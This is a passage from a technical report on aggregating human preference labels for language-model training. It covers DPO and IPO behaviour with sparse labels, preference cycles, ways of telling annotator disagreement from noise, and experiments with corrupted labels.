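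Another problem is that utility in the Bradley-Terry model measures consistency as much as strength of feeling. An annotator who chooses A over B 95% of the time has a utility gap of 2.9, while one who chooses B 73% of the time has a gap of 1. The first may care three times as much, or may just have read both answers more carefully. We can't tell which from the labels, so maximising the mean could give more weight to careful people and not to those with more at stake. If the minority in the two-group example are just more careful than the majority, a slightly positive reward may be reasonable.

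Giving full weight to strong preferences also risks catering to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. When annotators disagree about a fact, such as who is president of South Africa, the target should be the correct answer, but neither averaging their judgments nor following the majority guarantees it.

Whatever the target, it matters who the annotators are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if developers pool labels from unrepresentative contractors, the policy follows an implicit rule for combining those contractors' preferences, not society's. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and say a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

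The argument against a single reward is therefore weakest when it is based on mean utility alone. The reward's dependence on which answers are sampled is harder to defend, because adding paraphrases of a third answer should not change which of two others the model prefers, whether the developer wants to maximise the mean, follow the majority or protect the worst-off group.

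## How sparse labels and cycles distort a single reward

Even with unlimited labels, a single reward can misrepresent annotators who disagree. Most datasets leave out most pairs and have only one label for each pair they include, which adds further errors. A flexible model can learn an extreme preference from a near-tie, or a ranking that most annotators would reject. Neither error requires annotators to differ from each other.

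### One label looks like a unanimous vote

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time. Let h measure how far training has shifted the policy from B towards A, compared with the reference model:

h = log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

If a share p of the labels favours A, the average DPO loss on this pair is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

The slope of this loss with respect to h is β(σ(βh) − p), which is zero when σ(βh) = p. If p is 55%, βh is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a KL weight β of 0.1, h is about 2, so training raises the odds of A against B about 7.4 times.

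With a single label, the observed p is either 1 or 0. If the label favours A, the slope of the loss is −βσ(−βh), which is negative however large h becomes, so the loss has no minimum and h grows without limit. In the other 45% of cases, the label favours B and h decreases without limit, which is the wrong direction.

A higher β does not help when labels are unanimous. DPO determines the product βh, so doubling β normally halves h, the shift away from the reference model, but with unanimous labels the optimal shift is infinite for any β. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during training. Since there is no finite optimum here, the constraint is never enforced.

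In practice the gap grows slowly, because the slope shrinks exponentially as βh rises. Under plain gradient descent, h grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The size of the shift then depends on how long the developers train rather than on how strongly annotators prefer A.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO on three answers with one label for each pair. The first answer beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave almost all the probability to the first answer at every KL weight they tried. They also found that DPO pushes the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, no rejected answer ever wins, so this applies to all of them.

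### How identity preference optimisation bounds the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log-odds. On that scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the win rate itself, minus the usual KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution as

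π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is the average rate at which y beats the sampled answers. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so h can never exceed 1/β. For training on individual labels, the loss becomes

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h now measures the shift from the rejected answer to the chosen one. This loss has a finite minimum even when every label agrees. If two answers start out equally likely and A always wins, IPO gives A a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, whereas DPO gives it 100% at both.

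Label smoothing is a simpler way to keep the gap finite. The developer assumes each label has some chance of being wrong, say 10%, so a single label counts as a 90% preference. The table compares the three losses when annotators prefer A 55% of the time.

| Loss | βh with unlimited labels | βh with one label for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | Infinite |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing | 0.16 | 2.20 |
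| IPO | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The scales of DPO and IPO differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The shift from one label is finite but ten times too large under IPO, and about 14 times too large with smoothing. Neither method distinguishes a 55% preference from a unanimous one, because the single label is the same in both cases. With smoothing and β = 0.1, the gap is finite, but one label still multiplies the odds of A against B by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

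Early stopping, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as a standard remedy, also limits the gap. It can't distinguish near-ties from strong preferences either, except where the network has learned from many similar pairs.

IPO has drawbacks too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still be more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. At β = 0.1, this happens if the reference model makes the rejected answer more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one. Ratios that large are easy to reach when the chosen answer is longer, because every extra word lowers an answer's total probability. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the developer trusts the reference model.

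*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO also controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Training could cut A's probability to a tenth of its original value and B's to a 1,480th, which gives the right ratio at β = 0.1, and shift the lost probability to answers that no annotator has seen. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that infinitely many policies minimise the loss if the data cover only some of the possible answers.

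IPO also doesn't change which answer comes first when labels are plentiful. Its reward is the average win rate, so it ranks answers by their Borda count, as DPO does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report a four-answer example in which the two methods choose differently, and they count it in IPO's favour. In that example, one answer beats each of the others 75% of the time and has the highest Borda count. With evenly sampled pairs and unlimited labels, both losses should put that answer first, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers sampled the data or ran the training.

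All of these experiments used three or four abstract answers, not a language model. They show that IPO avoids infinite gaps, but not that models trained with it write better answers.

### Rankings created by the sampling plan

Even with unlimited labels, no single reward can fit a cycle in which annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time.

What the model learns depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare. As with Condorcet's three groups, the rewards tie if the three pairs are equally common. If the developers never compare A with C, the 7 to 3 odds of A beating B and of B beating C multiply to 49 to 9, so the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

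| Share of comparisons between A and C | Learned order | Predicted rate of A over C | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 84% | 30% |
| 10% | A, B, C | 71% | 30% |
| 20% | A, B, C | 60% | 30% |
| One third | Tie | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | C, B, A | 42% | 30% |

The remaining comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs. By symmetry, the developers could put any of the three answers first by choosing which pair to leave out.

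A standard check would not reveal the error in the first row. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. These would also include only A against B and B against C, which the model would predict as well as possible.

Policy training then magnifies the error. With β = 0.1 and no comparisons between A and C, it multiplies the odds of A against C by about 23 million, although 70% of choices between them would favour C. When these comparisons have a 20% share, the reward gap falls to 0.40, but training still multiplies the odds by 56.

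IPO does not solve this problem. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time, its targets are a shift of 0.2/β from B to A and another 0.2/β from C to B, which add up to 0.4/β from C to A. IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry formula, but the policy still has one probability per answer, so it can't represent a cycle. Its theory also assumes that developers draw both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution, which rules out a labeling plan that never compares A with C.

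A dataset with only two answers per prompt contains no cycles of this kind, but the same error can occur when a neural network learns preferences between types of answer. The labels might compare short answers with paragraphs and paragraphs with full pages, but never short answers with full pages. The network will still predict a preference between short answers and full pages, based on features they share with the answers that were compared. Even without a cycle, this prediction can be wrong. If annotators chose A over C 55% of the time, the prediction of 84% would have the right direction but greatly exaggerate the preference.

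### Choosing from more than two answers

A third answer can also mislead the reward model because of how the question is asked. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when annotators pick the best of several answers and developers fit the standard extension of Bradley-Terry, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about the wording. Each question offers two wordings of the more popular idea and one of the less popular idea. Supporters of the more popular idea split evenly between its two wordings, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The model matches these shares by giving the less popular idea a reward log(4/3) higher than that of either wording of the more popular one. If the annotators had seen one wording of each idea, the model would have ranked the more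 popular idea first.

Xu and colleagues calculate when this reversal happens if the language model generates the options. Let z be the share of its answers that express the popular idea. With three options per question, the reward model ranks the unpopular idea first whenever the majority is smaller than (1 + z)/3. At z = 0.8 this threshold is 60%, and with four options it rises to 66%. With two options it is always 50%, so the majority's idea ranks first. The method does worse when the language model already favours the popular idea, because versions of that idea compete with each other more often.

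They also tested this with a small PaLM 2 reward model and the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. As annotator, it chose GPT-4's answer over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. When each training question had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When each had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50% because it scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The experiment covers only one prompt and no human annotators, but the result follows from arithmetic. If GPT-4's 70% is split among three answers, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

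Converting the choices into pairs does not necessarily help. If a developer records the chosen answer as beating each answer the annotator passed over, the unpopular answer in the example with the 30%, 30% and 40% shares still wrongly beats each version of the popular one, by 40 to 30. A full ranking of the three answers would avoid the problem here, because 60% of annotators would rank both versions of the popular answer above the unpopular one.

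DPO fails in the same way when annotators choose among more than two answers. With ordinary pairs, neither DPO nor standard reward modelling has this problem, but some other methods do. One is inclusive learning, which uses the log-probability of an answer as its reward, without dividing by the reference model's probability. If annotators prefer the popular idea 60% of the time, this method makes each version of it 1.5 times as likely as each version of the unpopular one. If both ideas have ten versions, the policy expresses the popular one 60% of the time. If the unpopular idea has a hundred versions instead, that drops to 13%. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration. They argue that both methods would favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten.

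### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Extra answers can change the ranking even when annotators see only two at a time, as green did in the colour example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* confirms that the trained policy changes too. A policy trained on simulated comparisons of red and blue almost never chose red, but one trained on comparisons that also included green chose red almost every time.

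Near-duplicates can have the same effect. In the evenly sampled cycle, A, B and C tie. If the developers add a copy of C and again sample all pairs evenly, B wins 57% of its comparisons on average, C and its copy 50%, and A 43%. B now ranks first because it usually beats C, which appears twice.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formalize this as a requirement: if a developer adds an answer very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward and the other rewards should hardly change. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training does not meet this requirement. If a single Bradley-Terry reward described the choices, duplicates would do no lasting harm, because the same rewards would fit every pair. When the model is misspecified, duplicates matter because they determine how its errors are distributed.

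Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the answer space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. It then multiplies the loss on each pair by the weights of both answers. In the example, C and its copy would each get about half of C's original weight, which restores the tie. In a test with AI judges and answers to a single prompt, the weighted method was much less sensitive to added duplicates than the standard one.

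The guarantee assumes that answers close together by some measure, such as distance between text embeddings, are about equally good. "Use bleach on the stain" and "Never use bleach on the stain" are close in wording, but one could ruin a shirt that the other would save. A distance that treats them as near-duplicates would reduce the weight of the comparison that matters. The method also can't correct a plan that omits some pairs, because it only reweights existing comparisons.

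### Richer representations and cycles

A reward model treats two answers as the same if its internal representation does not distinguish them. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this fact to split a reward model's excess loss (its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor) into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging answers that annotators treat differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can fit, even after merging.

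In the 70% cycle, the representation determines whether the excess loss is embedding loss or agreement cost. If the representation merges A and C, the merged answer beats B half the time, because A beats B 70% of the time and C beats B 30% of the time. Equal rewards then fit perfectly, so there is no agreement cost, and the whole excess loss of 0.082 per label is embedding loss. If the representation separates all three answers, the embedding loss disappears, but a single reward can't fit the cycle, so the agreement cost is 0.082.

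Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for embedding loss and agreement cost, which move in opposite directions as the representation becomes more detailed. They tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments from MT-Bench. With more dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and the researchers conclude that a representation can be too small or too large.

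With unlimited data and exact fitting, however, a richer representation that keeps every distinction the smaller one made cannot raise the total loss, because the reward model can ignore the new distinctions. The intermediate minimum must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or representations that do not build on each other. The more secure finding is that as reward models get better at telling answers apart, more of their remaining error comes from preferences that no scalar reward can represent, and larger models will not remove that part.

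### When the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) defends a single reward on the grounds that, if the goal is to find the best answer, the reward only has to put answers in the right order. A developer who samples 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will pick the same answer whether its lead over the next is 0.1 or 10. Even large errors in the model's choice probabilities don't affect the result if the order is right.

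Sun and colleagues use this argument to justify a simpler method, which ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier's score serves as the reward. They compared this method with Bradley-Terry in over 12,000 runs with six language models, measuring how much answers improved when the reward was used to pick the best of 500. Existing reward models supplied the labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley-Terry was ahead when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. So the form of the model may matter less than its robustness to bad labels.

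They also found that comparing answers to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Such pairs are close to the 55% case, where a single label provides very little information. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators judge them more reliably.

However, Sun and colleagues assume that every answer has one true utility and that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, and they designed their simulated annotators to meet this assumption. A cycle has no true order to preserve, and the classifier's ranking still depends on which pairs are compared. If the developers never compare A with C in the 70% cycle, A wins 70% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 30%. The classifier therefore ranks A above C, as Bradley-Terry does. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the order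 itself was wrong.

The size of the gaps between rewards also matters when training includes a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues note that two reward functions that rank answers the same way lead to the same policy without a penalty, but generally not with one. Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the learned ones are 1, 0.1 and 0. With β = 0.1, the true rewards would multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by 2.7, while the learned ones multiply them by about 8,100. If the learned rewards were twice the true ones, doubling β would correct the error, but no single β can correct gaps distorted by different amounts. Saturation is an extreme case, in which the only label on a pair agrees with the 55% majority, so the order is right, but DPO still drives the other answer's probability towards zero.

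The defence is therefore strongest for picking the best of several samples on questions where annotators share a standard, such as whether a calculation is correct. Even there, high average accuracy on pairs may not be enough, because picking the best of 500 answers depends on the few with the highest scores. A reward model can order most pairs correctly and still overrate one answer unlike anything in its training data.

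## Separating disagreement from noise by changing the questions

When annotators split evenly between two answers, a developer could average out the noise, train separate models for separate tastes, or drop the pair. The right choice depends on why they split. More labels of the same kind won't reveal the reason, but asking different questions might.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which quantities are identifiable from each kind of question. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited answers to that kind of question would determine it.

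### What a forced choice hides

For a given pair, count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Let m be an annotator's average over many repetitions. Someone who always picks A has an m of 1, and someone who picks A 80% of the time has an m of 0.6. Three quantities then describe the population:

- The average preference μ is the mean of m across annotators.
- The lasting disagreement τ is the variance of m across annotators.
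- The hidden "no preference" share α is the share of responses that would be 0 if the interface allowed it.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators without a preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose. The share of labels for A is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever the values of τ and α, so even an unlimited number of anonymous labels would identify only μ.

A 50-50 split means that μ is zero. Three very different populations fit it:

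| Population | τ | α | Two annotators disagree | One annotator reverses | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally noisy, with a momentary leaning each time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps never waver | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a view | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An uneven split is also compatible with very different amounts of noise and disagreement. The exact limits are α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If 70% of labels favour A, μ is 0.4 and up to 60% of responses could be coin flips. At that limit, 40% of annotators always choose A, and half of the other 60% pick it by chance. The same split could also occur without any coin flips, if 70% of annotators always choose A and 30% always choose B, which makes τ 0.84.

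When two such populations require different actions, any rule that uses only the anonymous labels will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. Let p be an annotator's chance of choosing A, which varies between annotators and has a mean of q. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). An annotator who judges the pair twice gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 2q − 2E[p²] across annotators. The difference is

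2q(1 − q) − (2q − 2E[p²]) = 2(E[p²] − q²) = 2 Var(p)

Since m = 2p − 1, its variance τ is four times the variance of p. Therefore

disagreement between two annotators − disagreement of one annotator with themselves = τ/2

Suppose two annotators disagree 40% of the time and a single annotator reverses their own judgment 15% of the time. The gap is 25 percentage points, so τ is 0.5. If nobody ever reversed a judgment, τ would be 0.8. Five eighths of the disagreement between annotators is therefore lasting, and the rest comes from annotators' own inconsistency. If the reversal rate were also 40%, τ would be zero, and a model with several annotator types would have no lasting differences to fit.

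In the small retest described earlier, people reversed 32% of their choices. If that rate were typical, the average τ could not exceed 0.36, because two annotators disagree at most half the time on average.

The identity also holds for averages over many pairs, so using it takes fairly few labels per pair. With labels from two annotators and one repeat on each of 1,000 pairs, a developer could estimate the average τ in the example above to within about 0.08, if the labels are independent. Estimating τ this precisely for a single pair would take several hundred repeats. Repeats are therefore good for measuring how much of a dataset's disagreement is lasting, but not for finding which pairs it comes from.

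The identity assumes that an annotator's two choices are linked only by the annotator's preference. Annotators who remember their first choice may repeat it, which would make the estimate of τ too large. If their tastes drift between sessions, as those of most of Birnbaum's participants seemed to, the estimate will be too small. Leaving a few days between sessions reduces the effect of memory but may allow more drift. τ also includes consistent misreadings of the instructions as well as differences in taste.

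### Offering "no preference"

Asking annotators the same question twice can't separate those who have no view from those who are noisy, because both reverse their answers half the time. Adding a "no preference" option does separate them, since the share of people who choose it is α. But that option alone can't separate two opposed camps from a noisy population, because neither would choose it. Identifying all three quantities requires both repeated questions and a "no preference" option.

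Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, using 360 pairs split equally between those that called for averaging out noise, personalisation and further questions. Each pair had 512 anonymous labels, plus between 2 and 64 repeats and the same number of labels with a "no preference" option. Anonymous labels alone did no better than chance at telling the three groups apart. Adding only repeats or only the option left two groups mixed up with each other, while adding both reliably separated all three. Because the simulated annotators followed the model's own assumptions, these tests confirm the algebra but are not evidence about how people behave.

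The least realistic assumption is that people without a view choose as if by tossing a fair coin. They may instead pick the first answer or the longer one. We can then no longer estimate μ from anonymous labels, only μ + cα, where c is the bias of these forced choices, from −1 to 1. Suppose nobody has a view, but each annotator picks the longer answer 70% of the time. The labels look exactly like a 70% preference for length, and a reward model will learn to reward length. Repeating questions would not expose the mistake, because annotators would disagree with themselves as often as with each other (42% of the time), as would people with a weak but real preference for length. The button would expose it if people used it honestly.

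Some annotators may press "no preference" just to get past a difficult comparison. A single button also doesn't distinguish answers that are equally good from answers that are hard to compare, so developers who want to know the difference need separate buttons. They can also train on the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does this by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with the Davidson model, which gives ties their own probability.

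### Choosing from three answers

A developer who knows τ still doesn't know what the different annotators want. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study when the whole distribution of preferences can be inferred from annotators' choices. They assume that an annotator's reward for an answer is β·ψ, where ψ lists the answer's features and β lists how much that annotator values each one. They also assume that choices follow the usual logistic formula, or its standard extension to more than two options.

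One pair per annotator is not enough to separate disagreement from noise, even with unlimited annotators. If half of them have preferences β and half have −β, the two groups' choice rates for any pair add up to one, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, so every pair splits 50-50 whatever β is.

Offering annotators a third option separates disagreement from indifference. Suppose half the annotators value a full-page answer 2 units more than any short one, and half value it 2 units less. Against one short answer, the full page wins 50% of the time, as it would if nobody cared about length. Against two short answers, the first group chooses it with probability e²/(e² + 2), or 79%, and the second with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + 2), or 6%. Overall it wins 43% of the time, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

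The general theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, one choice from each of infinitely many annotators determines the distribution of β under four conditions:

- The absolute moments of β, m₁, m₂ and so on, are finite and satisfy the Carleman condition, which is that the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l is infinite. This stops the moments from growing too fast, and it holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.
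- The features of every option vary over an open set that includes the point where all of them are zero.
- β is independent of the features of the answers that an annotator sees.
- Each choice set has at least three options.

The third condition can fail when annotators write their own prompts, because what people ask about is related to what they like. The logistic formula is also a strong assumption, since it requires each annotator to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If nobody cares about length but everyone treats two similar short answers as one option, the full page wins half the time. The model would predict the same result for two camps with extreme and opposite tastes, so the similarity effect would look like heterogeneity.

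Pairs can identify the distribution of β if each annotator labels two of them, under conditions otherwise similar to those in Chidambaram and colleagues' proof. They conclude that pairs fail for any finite number of labels per annotator, but their proof covers only one label each. Since σ(t) = ½ + ½ tanh(t/2) and tanh is an odd function, single pairs identify only the odd moments of β, such as its mean, and not its variance. When the same annotator judges two pairs, the probability of choosing the first answer both times includes a product of two tanh terms. This product identifies the even moments, and the Carleman condition ensures that all the moments together determine the distribution. A developer who records annotator identities can therefore do without triples in principle, though estimating a complicated distribution from two labels per annotator would take a huge number of people.

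When the reward is linear, developers can learn the mean of β from single pairs by comparing nearly identical answers, where the logistic curve is almost straight. This is consistent with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that mean utility can't be learned from anonymous pairs, because their proof doesn't restrict the form of the utilities.

Learning one particular person's β takes much more data. That person must judge at least as many different pairs as there are features. This minimum applies only if their choice probabilities are known, so in practice the number is far higher.

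Chidambaram and colleagues also compared pairs and triples in a simulation with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated annotator made one choice from two or three phrases describing a personality. They trained a separate policy for each annotator type they inferred, then measured how often the best policy for each personality ranked new pairs correctly.

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
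|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Triples | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Triples helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to known types remained. Some of the gain may have come simply because a choice among three options provides more information.

### Asking for reasons

Annotators' explanations were a poor check on their labels in Wu's choice-blindness experiment, which presented some rejected answers to participants as their own choices. The 50 participants each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and explained ten of their choices, including all four that Wu had swapped. When they did not object to a swap, their explanations were about as long as those for unswapped choices and took about as long to write.

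AI raters, with manual checks, sorted the 200 explanations of swapped choices by which answer they described:

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the answer the person originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants defended the swapped answer in specific terms in only about a fifth of the trials. Among the explanations that fitted one answer or the other, 62% fitted the original choice. This suggests that many participants kept some of their original preference even though they missed the swap.

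Nobody in the experiment judged the same pair twice, so the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not a reversal rate and can't be used to calculate τ. Poor memory could even make repeated questions more useful, because people who forget their first answer can't copy it.

### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers can try to make people's choices fit the preference model, rather than changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in three experiments and two follow-ups, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle drives around a grid, then chose between pairs of short paths. The researchers knew the true reward because the scoring rules defined it.

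The study compared two rules for choosing between paths. Partial return adds up the points earned along a path. Regret measures how far the driving along it falls short of the best possible driving. Suppose one path collects coins while heading away from a valuable goal, and the other heads straight for the goal but stops short of it. Partial return favours the first path and regret favours the second.

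| Experiment | What the researchers changed | People per condition | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Showed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | Taught people to calculate one of them | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, follow-up | Gave the same training, then used a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
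| Wording | Changed only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

In the wording experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In the second follow-up, which added tunnels with random exits, ten people saw the decision-making question again and another ten saw a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither significantly shifted choices towards the rule it was meant to encourage. The new question was meant to make people consider the expected outcome, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. So wording can change the labels in ways its designers don't intend.

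The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because the tests compare individual labels and most conditions had only nine or ten people. The particular rules also matter less for language models, because the rules mostly coincide when annotators judge a single answer instead of a sequence of actions.

One objection is that training people to fit a model changes what their labels measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the training leaves people's underlying reward unchanged and affects only how they express it. This is plausible in a game where everyone has just learned the same scoring rules. The researchers could also check whether the learned reward led to good driving, and in most conditions it did so more often than the reward learned from the control group. But labels that fit the model better can still produce a worse reward. People trained to use partial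 return followed that rule more closely than the control group, yet the reward learned from their choices was worse, which the researchers attribute to a problem with identifying rewards from partial returns.

With real answers, there is no scoring rule to check an annotator's choices against. The annotator in the wine-stain example picks the shorter answer unless the other is noticeably more reliable. A developer could train this person to score every answer and always choose the one with the higher score. The cycle would disappear and Bradley-Terry would fit better, but only because the annotator had given up one of the three original choices. The model would still be misspecified, and no test of fit could detect it.

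Even a general question like "Which answer do you prefer?" influences the labels, because it leaves each annotator to decide how much accuracy, length and tone should count. Telling annotators which of these to judge seems reasonable if the developer knows what the labels are for. Training them to be consistent is riskier, because their inconsistencies may be evidence that a single reward score can't represent their preferences. An untrained control group would help check for this. If a reward learned from trained annotators predicts the control group's choices worse than one learned from untrained annotators, the training has probably done more than reduce noise.

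Developers could also ask several questions and keep the answers separate, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing it when judged by partial return, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret. Both judgments are useful, and a single question about which path is better would mix them up.

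## Training experiments with conflicting and corrupted labels

Developers usually can't ask annotators new questions. They train on the labels they have, including the errors and disagreements, so it matters which of these the model learns. Some experiments use labels from annotators who disagreed. Others deliberately reverse some of the labels in an ordinary dataset.

### Decisive rewards on divided pairs

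Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models, built on Llama 3 8B, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and held out about 500 pairs from each for testing. One version learned from the majority label for each pair and another from every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to whichever answer it favoured, which is always at least 50%. This measures the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

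| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators call a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators diverge | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators strongly prefer opposite answers | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
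| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

On MultiPref, both models were most confident about the pairs where annotators had strong, opposite preferences. The answers in these pairs may differ in obvious ways, such as length, that also strongly affect the reward.

Training on all labels lowered confidence by about 12 points on MultiPref and 4 on HelpSteer2, but by nearly as much on agreed pairs as on diverging ones. It did reduce overall overconfidence. On MultiPref, the majority-label model was 76% confident on average but matched only 66% of individual annotators' labels, while the all-label model was 65% confident and matched 65%. On HelpSteer2, overconfidence fell from about four points to one. The comparison is rough because the confidence figures include ties, but it suggests that training on all labels brings a reward model's average confidence close to the right level without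 helping it distinguish divisive pairs.

The size of the reward gap did not help identify strongly divided pairs. The Bradley-Terry models gave a strongly divided pair a smaller gap than another pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models favor one response even when annotators' preferences diverge. Random annotator errors may explain part of this result. If they explained all the disagreement, nobody could predict from the text which held-out pairs annotators would split on. But reward models that also output a spread of rewards predict these splits somewhat better than chance, so the text must contain some information about disagreement that a single reward doesn't capture.

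In the same study, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. A developer who replaced annotators with such a judge would lose the information about where people disagree before training starts.

### How many labels can be wrong

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a randomly chosen share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion). The average reward gap on test pairs halved at about 16% swapped labels for the DeBERTa model and 33% for the Gemma model.

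DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points when 10% of labels were swapped, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%, which brought it down to chance.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If annotators choose A at rate p and a random share s of the labels are swapped, the observed rate p′ satisfies

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

If 30% of labels are flipped at random (s = 30%), an 80% preference for A looks like 62%. The fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still ranks higher, as it does for any s below 50%. The number of labels needed to learn the right order grows as 1/(1 − 2s)², which is about 1.6 times as many as with clean labels when s is 10% and about six times as many when s is 30%.

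By the same formula, the gap should halve at 25% for weak preferences and earlier for strong ones. DeBERTa's 16% fits this, but Gemma's 33% is too high. Gemma, the larger model, may not have reached its best-fitting rewards in one pass through the data.

If all gaps shrink by the same factor, picking the best of several samples is unaffected and a smaller KL weight restores the trained policy, so the halved gap would not be the hidden damage Wu takes it for. The damage comes when the order of the answers changes. DeBERTa's ranking differed from that of the model trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs at 10% corruption and on 20% at 30% corruption.

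To see how this affects a policy, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard. By its scores, the gain from picking the best of 64 was 0.335 with no corruption and about zero when half the labels were swapped. Yet every corrupted model scored its own picks higher as the number of samples grew.

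Both results were inevitable. Swapping half of the labels at random removes all information about which answer is better, and the highest score among 64 answers can't be lower than the highest among the first eight, whatever the scores measure. The experiment illustrates that a rising reward is no evidence of improvement, but the 50% result is little use for predicting the effects of realistic levels of noise.

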